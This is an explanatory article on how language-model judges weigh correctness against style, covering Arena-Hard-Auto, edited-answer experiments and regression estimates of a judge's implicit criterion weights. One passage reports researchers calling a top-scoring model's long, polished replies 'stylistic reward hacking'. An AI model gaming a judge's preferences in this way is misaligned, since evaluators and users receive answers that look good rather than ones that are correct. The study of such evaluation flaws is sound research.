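# How Language-Model Judges Weigh Correctness Against Style

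## What a language-model judge is given and what it returns

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two, usually written by other language models. Developers rank models by these verdicts. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), they also use single verdicts as training labels, as warnings that a new version has got worse, and as evidence in safety reviews. The judge has to weigh qualities such as accuracy and charm in a single decision, even when an answer has only one of them. How much each quality counts often depends more on the judge than on its written instructions.

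### Why models grade open-ended answers

A short program can check a number or mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, explained why older tools fail on such requests. Rules that recognise a good blog post are hard to write, and traditional automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which this request lacks.

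People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. The best-known human benchmark is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Zheng and colleagues proposed using strong chat models in place of the voters. Developers had already trained many of those models on human preferences, so there was some reason to expect similar verdicts. A model can also grade thousands of answers in a short time and attach a written explanation to each grade. However, the explanation is also generated text and may not give the actual reason for the grade.

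### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In single-answer grading, also called pointwise scoring, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers and returns a winner or a tie. Either method can include a reference solution, which helps most with mathematics and other questions that the judge might answer incorrectly on its own.

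Comparing every pair of models soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores avoid this problem, but they may miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge model. The choice also depends on the purpose. Preference training usually uses pairwise verdicts, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback and rubric-based grading among the tasks that need an absolute score. A student wants to know how good a solution is, regardless of what others handed in.

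Two benchmarks appear often in this literature. MT-Bench, from the same paper by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's.

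### One comparison in Arena-Hard-Auto

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a third benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model scored the prompts on seven qualities, including specificity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers discarded the low-scoring prompts and sampled two from each of 250 topic clusters, for a total of 500.

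The tested model answers every prompt, and the benchmark pairs each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is the same for every tested model, and in the original set-up it was an early version of GPT-4. A model's score measures how well its answers do against the baseline's.

The judge, originally GPT-4-Turbo, receives the prompt and two answers, named "assistant A" and "assistant B". Its instructions require it to write its own answer to the prompt first, then compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes it finds. It must next consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, then their creativity where the task calls for it, and finally any important information they lack. It ends with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. Some later versions of the instructions use "much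 better" instead of "significantly better".

Li and colleagues print one complete judgment. The user asked for a melody in the style of a folk tune, written in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers. GPT-4 was assistant A and GPT-3.5-Turbo was assistant B. The judge wrote its own tune in D major before comparing the two answers. It credited A with a traditional two-part form, described B as simpler, and criticized B for a rest it called unusual in folk music. It set creativity aside because the task was to imitate a tradition, reported no significant mistakes in either answer, and returned "A slightly better".

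Both answers contain mistakes. The tunes have a time signature of four beats to the bar, but the bars in A have two beats and those in B have three. GPT-3.5-Turbo also said that its melody had four measures, when it has sixteen. One example can't show how often judges miss such mistakes, but it gives an idea of what a verdict can be based on. The judge decided by how traditional the form was, which the instructions don't mention, though it bears on whether the answer did what the user asked.

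After the first verdict, the benchmark swaps the two answers and runs the judge again to counter position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. Two runs for each of 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments per tested model. Researchers combine the two runs in different ways. For their own experiments, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both positions, and otherwise called a tie. Yorke converts the five labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and averages the two runs. Li and colleagues feed all the judgments into a Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one strength score per competitor.

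Arena-Hard's procedure has stayed much the same since 2024, but its components have changed. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). For the hard prompts, Yorke's set-up uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline and GPT-4.1, the default in the benchmark's code, as the judge. The official configuration in the benchmark's documentation uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies a statistical correction for style. Two Arena-Hard scores may therefore come from different judges and different baselines.

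### Criteria, rubrics and the missing rule

A criterion is one named quality that the judge must assess, such as correctness or style. A rubric is the written set of criteria. The judge's rating on one criterion is a criterion score, and its overall decision about the answer or the pair is the verdict. The meaning of "rubric" varies slightly between sources. *RubriX* (2026) describes an evaluation tool called Ragas, in which a rubric describes each score level, typically from 1 to 5, and the judge returns the level that fits best. The definition used here is closer to that of *RubricHub* (2026), where rubric-based evaluation means splitting quality into criteria that a person can interpret.

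Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, rewrote the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt around five criteria:

- **Correctness:** the information is factually right, without typos or misleading generalisations, and the answer follows the user's instructions.
- **Completeness:** the intended audience finds everything it needs in order to understand the answer.
- **Safety:** the answer leaves out any part that would break the law or might cause harm.
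- **Conciseness:** the answer does not ramble.
- **Style:** the vocabulary and sentences are varied, the tone is friendly, and there are no needless lists or stock introductions.

The judge compares the two answers on each of the five criteria, giving a label from the five-level scale and a brief justification. It then gives an overall verdict on the same scale, so one reply contains six labels. Under the instructions, the judge must not mix criteria or use any others, and must choose a tie when in doubt. The instructions contain no rule for deriving the verdict from the other five labels.

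Other common prompts also leave the weighting of criteria to the judge, and often don't require a separate score for each one. The standard MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without weights. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a single rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With either prompt, a reader may have no criterion scores to compare with the verdict.

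The gap doesn't matter when one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on some. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and any sensible way of combining the scores then picks the same winner. When each answer is better on some criteria, the winner can depend on how they are weighted. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) added a step for such cases. After scoring the five criteria, the judge must consider how much each should count for the task, and whether factuality matters more than style, but it still chooses the weights itself.

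### Explicit and implicit preferences

No judge can choose between two different answers without preferring some qualities to others. Feuer and colleagues divide these preferences by where they come from. An explicit preference comes from the instructions. An implicit one is something the judge brings to the task, either independently of the instructions or in violation of them. (They write of explicit and implicit "bias", in the technical sense of any leaning that lets a model decide, which need not be a fault.)

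The two ways of being implicit call for different remedies. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, so its author can fairly call it an error when a judge rewards length. The five-criterion rubric sets no priorities, so a judge that gives style far more weight than correctness breaks no instruction and is only settling a question the rubric's author left open. An author can set priorities without using numbers. In one of Yorke's set-ups, the instructions make accuracy primary and require technical claims to be right even when the other response is more helpful.

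The line between explicit and implicit is not sharp, and Feuer and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat subjective. They expected a judge given five unranked criteria to weight them equally. Another reader might take the order of the list as a ranking, since correctness comes first, or might think that the right weights differ between a medical question and a birthday poem. Departing from equal weights is therefore not a mistake in itself. The departure in their experiments drew attention because of its direction, with style scores following the verdict more closely than correctness scores did.

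A criterion's implicit weight is how much it influences the verdict when the instructions don't specify an amount or specify a different one.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A explains plainly and correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there because the air pressure is lower, so pasta cooks more slowly. Answer B gives the same explanation in warm, polished sentences, but falsely adds that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back up to 100 °C. A spoonful of salt in a pot of water raises the boiling point by only a small fraction of a degree.

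A judge scores both answers from 1 to 5. On correctness A gets 5 and B gets 3, a difference (A minus B) of +2. On style A gets 3 and B gets 4, a difference of −1. If the verdict follows a weighted sum of the differences, then

overall difference = (weight of correctness × 2) + (weight of style × −1)

and A wins when the result is above zero. Equal weights of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so A wins. A weight of 0.2 on correctness and 0.8 on style gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and B wins with the same criterion scores. If the two weights add up to 1, the verdict turns at a correctness weight of one third.

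The sum describes the judge's behavior from outside. A language model writes text that ends with a label, and it need not multiply or add anything to produce that label. The verdict alone also doesn't reveal its cause. If the judge had failed to detect that the tip was false, it might have scored both answers 5 on correctness. The difference in correctness would then be 0, and equal weights would give −0.5, again a win for B. A judge that misses an error can therefore return the same label as one that detects it but gives it little weight. Telling them apart requires the criterion scores or an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

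### Factual errors and stylistic errors

A factual error is a false claim in an answer. A stylistic error is a fault of tone, length, wording or format that leaves the claims unchanged. Feuer and colleagues introduced both kinds deliberately. They made the factual errors by hand, changing one important fact in each answer so that a condition that always held now never held. For the stylistic errors, they had a language model rewrite the answers, for instance in an irritating, sarcastic tone or with as much repetition as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim. Zheng and colleagues isolated excess length more cleanly. They took answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which lengthened the answer without adding information.

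Some faults are hard to classify as correctness or style. If B had written that salt "will certainly" shorten the cooking time noticeably, its confidence would make the claim false, because the evidence supports at most "might, very slightly". A brisk or self-assured tone is a matter of style if every statement is true as worded. A missing caveat can be a fault of either kind. "Cook the pasta two minutes longer" may be sound advice in a hill town and wrong on a high pass, so whether it is false depends on what the user was asking about. The five-criterion rubric would put the missing caveat under correctness, which covers misleading generalisations. That criterion also covers typos, which are faults of style by the definition above.

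Omissions are harder still. An answer that says only that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, without mentioning air pressure, contains no false sentence but gives the reader less than half of the reason. The five-criterion rubric counts this omission under completeness, and the original Arena-Hard-Auto prompt has a separate step for missing information. An omission that leads the reader to believe something false is as harmful as a factual error, even if every sentence in the answer is true. Omissions also complicate experiments that shorten answers to test style, because removing a claim changes the content too.

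## The Arena-Hard experiments on style and factual errors

The idea that judges weight criteria implicitly comes from two experiments on Arena-Hard-Auto by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues. They posted their paper, *Style Over Substance*, in September 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025 as *Style Outweighs Substance*. In the first experiment, the judge scored answers on five criteria and then gave a verdict. In the second, the researchers altered one model's answers in four ways and measured how far its score fell.

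### Five scores and a verdict

Feuer and colleagues kept Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts and its baseline, GPT-4-0314, but replaced the judge's instructions with the five-criterion prompt. The judge no longer wrote its own answer first. They told it not to favour longer answers or answers that resembled its own style, and that short answers usually do better on correctness and conciseness. To save money, they replaced the usual judge, GPT-4-Turbo, with the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini for the scores they list from both experiments.

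Their list covers twelve models, including the baseline, whose score is 50 by definition. Seven are versions of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, that various groups trained to act as assistants. Two are OpenAI models. The last two are Llama-3-8B without any assistant training and OPT-125m, a far smaller model.

Surprisingly, the top scorer was Magpie+DPO, a version of Llama-3-8B, which scored 67.8, well ahead of GPT-4. Its developers had trained it on Magpie, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and then with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The judge gave this model 73.9 for completeness, 72.8 for style and 17.0 for conciseness. It scored only 54.4 for correctness and 51.0 for safety, close to level with GPT-4.

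Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges favour style and completeness even when nobody tells them to. They thought the small model had learned to write long, instructive and blandly polite replies to everything, and called this "stylistic reward hacking".

They supported this with Pearson correlations between each criterion's scores and the overall scores. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. The table gives their mean correlations over four judge models, next to correlations calculated from the GPT-4o-mini scores with and without the two weakest models.

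| Criterion | Mean of four judges | GPT-4o-mini, all twelve models | GPT-4o-mini, without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.982 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.972 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.076 | −0.649 |

### What lies behind the correlations

Correctness correlates strongly with the verdict even in the original figures, though less strongly than style does. Most of the gap comes from two models too weak to use as assistants. Llama-3-8B without assistant training and OPT-125m score below 0.5 overall and below 3 on correctness, while the next-worst model, Bagel, scores 8.4 overall and 28.5 on correctness. The relation between correctness and the verdict therefore bends sharply at the low end, which lowers a linear correlation. Without the two models, correctness and safety each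 correlate with the verdict almost as strongly as style does.

The scores still differ in scale, which a correlation ignores. Among the other ten models, an overall score 10 points higher goes with a style score about 10 points higher, a correctness score about 4 points higher and a safety score about half a point higher. Feuer and colleagues noticed that the correctness scores were closer together and suggested that the judge was more ambivalent about correctness. The answers may also have differed less in correctness than in style, or the judge may often have called a tie, as its instructions required when in doubt. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because they record the judge's opinion of what was correct and nobody checked the facts independently.

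The first experiment is better evidence that the judge disregarded conciseness than that it disregarded correctness. The rubric asked for conciseness, yet among the ten stronger models the more concise ones tended to do worse. GPT-4-0613, a later version of GPT-4, scored 64.0 on conciseness and GPT-3.5 scored 65.5, but both finished below Meta's own assistant version of Llama-3-8B overall, which scored 27.6 on conciseness. A plain average of the five criterion scores would reverse that order, giving GPT-4-0613 46.4, GPT-3.5 45.4 and the Llama model 43.9. Averaging win rates only roughly approximates weighting the judge's labels equally, but it shows that the ranking depended on how much conciseness counted.

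All these correlations are also calculated across models, with each model contributing one average over 500 prompts, so the figure of 0.999 for style is calculated from only a handful of points. A model that writes better than its rivals may also be right more often. The averages for style and correctness would then both rise with the overall score, even if the judge had decided every comparison on only one of the two qualities. Averaging also hides the comparisons that would reveal a preference, where one answer is more correct and the other is better written.

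A high correlation also does not prove that the style score caused the verdict. The judge produced all six labels in one reply, so a general impression of the answer could have shaped them all. A factor analysis in the same paper, with GPT-4o as the judge, found that scores for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together.

### Four ways to alter an answer

The second experiment comes closer to a causal test because the researchers edited the answers. They applied one kind of edit to every reply from Magpie+DPO, the top-scoring model, and ran the benchmark again with the same instructions to the judge.

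| Edit | How the researchers made it | Loss of score | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answer with as few different words as possible | 8% | 62 |
| Wrong | The research team changed one important fact by hand | 13% | 59 |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini shortened the answer as much as it could | 63% | 25 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone cynical, rude and jeering | 96% | 3 |

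The losses must be percentages of the original score, because a model with 67.8 points can't lose 96. The last column assumes a starting score of 67.8. On that assumption, Magpie+DPO would still have beaten GPT-4 if each of its answers had contained a false statement, but sarcasm would have lowered its score almost to that of a model with no assistant training.

In all three rewrites, GPT-4o-mini had to keep the core meaning and leave any factual errors uncorrected. For the concise version, it also had to remove flourishes, helpful tips and code comments. For the sarcastic version, it had to try to annoy the reader without writing anything toxic.

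The paper prints every version of one answer. A user asked whether it was possible to create a "dqa chatbot" that answers questions from CSV files (plain-text tables) and PDFs. Magpie+DPO called this a fantastic idea and wrote a plan of roughly 400 words, with sections on architecture, implementation and tools. In a bullet point headed "Data Normalization", it advised making sure that the data extracted from PDFs "is normalized and formatted consistently with the CSV data".

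For the wrong version, the researchers changed this to "is not normalized and formatted inconsistently with the CSV data" and left everything else alone. The new advice is plainly bad, but it also contradicts the rest of the bullet, which still has the heading "Data Normalization" and still gives easy querying as its purpose. A reader could take it for a typo and follow the rest of the plan. Other edits may have done more damage, but in this example the error is a small part of a long answer.

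The sarcastic rewrite changes the tone of nearly every line. It opens by praising the user's "groundbreaking revelation" and explains the step that extracts text from PDFs with the remark that "reading is overrated". It also drops some content. The original plan offered a choice of two language-processing libraries for the first step, which the rewrite replaces with a joke about endless options, though one of the two still appears in a list at the end. The mockery makes some of the advice hard to take seriously, such as an optional database presented as a way to complicate things further.

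The concise version keeps the headings and most of the steps but drops several explanations. For example, it still names the PDF tools but omits which one suits plain text and which suits structured data. It also drops Magpie+DPO's expansion of "dqa" as "data quality assurance", which was probably wrong, since the user more likely meant document question answering.

The bland version barely differs from the original. "Fantastic" became "great", and some sentences got shorter. GPT-4o-mini was supposed to reduce the variety of words, but in one place it increased it. In the original, the chatbot "receives" a question in both of its procedures, and GPT-4o-mini changed only the first "receives" to "gets". If the other rewrites changed as little, the 8% loss is weak evidence of how much varied vocabulary influenced the judge.

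### Reading the losses

Feuer and colleagues argued from these figures that the judge's priorities may not match what developers want from their models, because sarcasm is a minor failure of helpfulness while a wrong answer seriously violates honesty. That comparison requires edits of similar size, but the wrong version of the chatbot plan differed from the original by one clause and the sarcastic version by dozens. A fairer comparison would have put a false claim in every paragraph of the wrong version, or a single rude remark in an otherwise polite one.

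The instructions also explain part of the result. Under the style criterion, answers should be conversational and friendly unless the user wants something else, so a judge that marks down jeering answers is following the rubric. It may prefer the other answer even without giving style extra weight. Suppose an unedited answer beats GPT-4's by one step on completeness and one on style, loses by one on conciseness, and ties on correctness and safety. With equal weights, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = +1, a win. If sarcasm lowers the style label from +1 to −2, the sum becomes −2, a clear loss. When two answers are close on everything else, a large fault on one criterion can decide the verdict under almost any weights.

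The same arithmetic makes the small penalty for false facts harder to explain. In this example, lowering the correctness score from 0 to −1 would have turned the win into a tie, and lowering it to −2 would have turned it into a loss. With equal weights, the model should then have lost much more than 13% over 500 prompts, unless most of its answers had been winning by a wider margin.

As with the false cooking tip in the pasta example, the overall result doesn't show whether the judge missed the errors or gave them little weight. A loss of about 13% could come from a judge that missed 87% of the errors and turned every win into a defeat when it caught one, or from a judge that caught every error but seldom changed its verdict. The correctness labels before and after the edit would help distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the overall losses. It also reports no human verdicts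 on the edited answers, so there is no standard for how much one bad bullet point in a long plan should count against an answer. GPT-4's competing answers may also have contained errors.

Of the penalties, the one for brevity most directly contradicts the judge's instructions. The judge was told to value conciseness and not to favor length, yet shortening the answers lowered the score by almost two thirds. Some of this drop was justified, because completeness was also a criterion and the shortened chatbot plan had lost useful explanations. How much was justified depends on how much content the other rewrites removed, which one example can't show. The result agrees with the twelve-model scores, in which the more concise assistants generally did worse.

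The difference in score between bland and wrong answers deserves less attention. It is about three points, and the paper gives no margins of error for the losses. When Yorke ran an unchanged set-up three times with a newer judge, the totals differed by about one point. The difference may well be real, but the two kinds of rewrite were too dissimilar for it to show how the judge weighed dull wording against factual errors.

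### Changing the benchmark and adding references

Feuer and colleagues also changed parts of Arena-Hard-Auto one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked how closely the models' new scores followed the old ones. Having the judge answer the question itself first and judging every pair in both orders made very little difference, though both precautions require a lot of extra computation. The judge's instructions mattered considerably more, and the choice of baseline model mattered most.

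Changing the questions had little effect on how the judge ranked the models. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge applies much the same preferences to every subject, which would be a problem in medicine, where specialist knowledge counts, or in law, which has its own conventions of style. But even a perfect judge might rank the models similarly on new questions, because a model that is good at one kind of question is often good at others. Telling these explanations apart would require questions on which the models' true order is known to change.

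In a newer test of the instructions, in October 2026, Yorke told the judge, GPT-4.1, to put accuracy first. The model under test, GPT-4.1 mini, scored about half a point lower against o3-mini than under the original criteria, a change too small to distinguish from zero. However, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 26.9% of the prompts. Most of this was ordinary inconsistency, since 21.2% of outcomes changed when Yorke reran the original set-up and 19.3% changed when he reran the accuracy-first one. The change in criteria produced a rate 6.7 percentage points above the average of those two. Nobody had marked which answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra changes favoured correct answers. With only two models, it also can't show whether the new instructions would have reordered a longer ranking.

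A further test in the 2024 paper tried to exploit the judge. Earlier work had reported an authority bias, in which judges give an answer credit for citing references even when the references are irrelevant. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of a Llama-3-8B model trained on a dataset called Tulu2 and padded them in two ways:

- They sorted the benchmark's 250 topics into eleven broad subjects, collected genuine references for each subject, and added them to the end of every answer. The score fell by 49%.
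- They collected GPT-4's own answers to the questions, found five to seven references related to each, and spread them through the text in a formal citation style. The score fell by 48%.

The judge's explanations for the lower mark often described the references as unnecessary. So the judge did not reward every sign of effort or learning, and here it applied the rule against padding that it seemed to neglect elsewhere. The two tests used different models, so they don't show that a needless reference lowered the score four times as much as a false fact. If the Tulu2 model started near the 14 points it has in the twelve-model list, losing half its score meant losing about 7 points. The false facts lowered Magpie+DPO's score by about 9.

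### Limits and later work

Feuer and colleagues were more cautious about their findings than the paper's title suggests. They tested only one benchmark, because judge-based benchmarks are expensive to run, and they warned that other judges, prompts or baselines could behave quite differently. They advised against treating the results as firm evidence that all such benchmarks share any particular bias. A language model wrote most of the altered answers, and the four edits covered only a small part of what can go wrong with an answer. They also wanted tests in languages other than English.

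No published study appears to have repeated the whole design (five criterion scores, a verdict and the four edits) with judges from 2025 or 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the researchers put the edited-answer experiment at $25 in API fees.

The closest follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer et al., 2025), used the same benchmark and criteria with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. It reported no experiments with altered answers, but it did examine individual verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini, the five criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the final model rankings but at most 74% of the variation in individual verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they explained 29% of the variation in individual verdicts when the model reasoned before answering and at most 13% when it did not. Near-perfect correlations between models, like those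 of 2024, can therefore occur even when individual verdicts follow the criteria only loosely. Conciseness had almost no influence on the verdict, even with the added step in which the judge considered the weights.

A separate paper with nearly the same title, *Style over Substance*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash as judges of conversations among several people. Their agreement with human raters was close to chance, and the paper describes them as classifiers of style. Social dialogue is very different from Arena-Hard's technical questions, so this result raises the same concern about newer models but doesn't confirm the 2024 figures. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) examined small edits that make a scientific claim go beyond its evidence, and found that judges were much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at reacting to relevant ones.

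Judges also differ in how they weigh criteria. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how strongly various qualities predict a judge's preferences. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave empathy more weight than correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B put following instructions ahead of correctness. The losses measured with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in 2024 therefore don't reliably predict how another judge would rate the same four edits.

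## Estimating the weights behind a judge's verdict

Researchers can estimate a judge's implicit weights if it returns criterion scores along with its verdict. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues compared each criterion with the verdict separately, using one average score per model. Regression includes all the criteria at once and can use every individual verdict. It finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the criterion scores match the verdicts as closely as possible.

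### Fitting an equation to the verdicts

For pairs of answers, the procedure has four steps:

1. Have the judge compare many pairs. For each pair, record the difference in score on every criterion, and the verdict as a number.
2. Write an equation with unknown weights. For two criteria it is: verdict = intercept + (weight of correctness × difference in correctness) + (weight of style × difference in style) + residual.
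3. Have a computer find the intercept and weights that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Statisticians call this least squares.
4. Read the fitted weights, or coefficients, and check how well the equation predicts the verdicts.

The intercept is the predicted verdict when two answers have equal scores, so a judge that favours the first answer would have an intercept above zero. The residual is the part of a verdict that the scores don't predict. The equation for single answers is the same, but with scores instead of differences.

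Suppose a judge compares 500 pairs, with verdicts from −2 (B much better) to +2 (A much better), and the fit gives

verdict = 0.05 + (0.2 × difference in correctness) + (0.6 × difference in style)

In the pasta example, A led by two points on correctness and trailed by one on style. The equation predicts 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.15, a slight lean towards B, the answer with the false tip about salt. If the judge returned "B slightly better", coded as −1, the residual is −0.85.

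Dividing the style weight by the correctness weight gives 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so one point of style makes up for three points of correctness. B's one-point lead in style had to make up for only a two-point deficit in correctness. Ignoring the intercept, A would have won if the ratio had been below two. A ratio of two is equivalent to the turning point in the original example, where the correctness weight was one third.

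This reading depends on using raw scores. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, a 1982 paper on human raters, recommended the raw-score weight as the best index of importance because it is the expected change in the overall rating when one cue changes by one unit. The rate is still only as meaningful as the units. If a judge rarely scores correctness below 4 out of 5, a one-point drop may indicate a serious error, and a three-point drop may never occur.

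The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the equation accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals ÷ sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their mean)

It is 1 when the equation predicts every verdict exactly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average verdict each time.

Many judges return only a winner. Researchers then predict a probability, by passing the weighted sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

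probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

where z = intercept + (weight of correctness × difference in correctness) + (weight of style × difference in style)

When z is 0, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer. With an intercept of 0 and weights of 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for style, the pasta pair has z = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins about 38% of the time. The exchange rate is again three points of correctness for one point of style, so if A led by three points on correctness instead of two, z would be 0.

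### Policy capturing, and what a coefficient means

Psychologists used this method on people before it was applied to language models. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) wanted to describe how a clinician turns test scores, symptoms and biographical facts into one judgment about a patient. He described every patient by the same set of variables, gave the clinician nothing else, and modelled the judgment as a weighted sum of those variables. Others had already suggested the method, and he cites a 1954 study that used regression on judgments of intelligence from inkblot tests. The method became known as policy capturing. It is also called judgment analysis, and Stewart (2022) insists that the two terms mean the same procedure.

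Hoffman used the word "paramorphic" in his title because such a model relates the information a clinician receives to the clinician's judgment, but need not match the steps in the clinician's thinking. The model is adequate if it predicts the judgments well. The same is true of an equation fitted to an LLM judge.

The coefficients are also harder to interpret for language models than for Hoffman's clinicians. The researcher gave the clinicians their information, so any consistent pattern in their judgments had to come from it. An LLM judge reads the whole answer and produces the criterion scores itself. The regression therefore relates one output of the judge to others, and the answer may have influenced the verdict in ways that none of the scores capture.

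A regression coefficient is also not a causal effect. Hoffman borrowed a textbook example in which one item of information correlates 0.4 with the judgment, and a second correlates 0.707 with the first but not at all with the judgment. Regression gives them standardised weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second weight looks substantial, but it would be the same if the judge had never seen that item. Hoffman preferred "relative weights", which multiply each coefficient by the item's correlation with the judgment and divide by R². In this example they are 1 and 0. Relative weights solve this problem, but heavy overlap between criteria, which is common with LLM judges, can still make any set of weights unreliable.

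Accurate predictions can also mislead because a classifier may rely on features the judge ignored. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) trained simple classifiers, including a logistic regression, to predict which answers to mathematics problems a judge would favour. The classifiers saw only word choice and sequences of parts of speech, yet they correctly predicted 70–75% of the decisions. The researchers took this as a sign that judges rely partly on superficial cues. But stronger models may have a recognisable way of writing. In that case, a judge that checked only the mathematics would also favour their answers, and the classifiers could still predict its decisions from the wording. Only an experiment that edits the answers can settle which explanation is right.

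### When the fit is good

The method works very well on graders who actually add up points. *Autorubric (2026)*, which describes a framework for grading with rubrics, includes student answers marked by teaching assistants. The data recorded which criteria each answer met and its total score, but not how many points each criterion was worth. Least squares recovered weights close to the intended one or two points per criterion, and R² was between 0.985 and 0.994 for three of the four questions.

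For the remaining question, R² was only 0.542. Thirteen students had received the full nine points although the records showed them meeting none of the criteria, because the assistants had graded those answers as a whole. The assistants had also adjusted about 17% of the scores by one or two points. *Autorubric* mentions both causes, but its equation already subtracts the adjustments, so the thirteen answers probably lowered R² the most. A small group of answers graded differently can lower R² for a whole question, so the low figure doesn't mean that the assistants ignored the rubric on half the answers.

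### Schematic adherence

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues used regression to test how closely LLM judges follow a rubric on Arena-Hard-Auto. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of variation in a judge's verdicts explained by its scores on the rubric's five criteria.

They fitted two equations to each judge. The linear equation is a weighted sum like the one above, but with five criteria. The polynomial equation adds the square of each score and the product of every two scores, for fifteen more terms. A squared term lets extreme scores count for more or less than a straight line would predict. A product lets the importance of one criterion depend on another, as when good style counts only if the answer is correct. Hoffman had proposed products because clinicians, too, may interpret one piece of information in light of another. Schematic adherence is the higher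 of the two equations' R² values, and the rest of the variation is unexplained.

| Judge | R², linear | R², polynomial | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
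| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

The ranges cover two runs with different sets of competing models. The fifteen extra terms raise R² by less than 0.04 for every judge, even though adding terms can never lower R² on the data used for the fit. So the unexplained variation doesn't come from judges combining their scores in a mildly curved or interactive way.

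Feuer and colleagues also defined two measures of how unequal a judge's weights are, both of which ignore the sign of each weight. Weight disparity is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Weight entropy is the sum of −*p* × log *p* over the criteria, where *p* is each criterion's share of the total weight. With five equal weights, disparity is 0 and entropy is at its maximum, about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If one of the five criteria has all the weight, disparity rises to 2 and entropy falls to 0. The weights of 0.2 and 0.6 in the pasta example give a disparity of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.56, against a maximum of 0.69 for two criteria. The paper doesn't report either measure for the four judges, so its results concern how closely verdicts follow the criteria, not how unequal the weights are.

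### Why a fit can be low

Feuer and colleagues concluded that many popular judges fail to carry out the rubric as instructed. Another possible explanation is that they instructed the judge to weight the criteria to suit each task. A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a legal question and a birthday poem, but the regression fits a single set of weights to all the questions.

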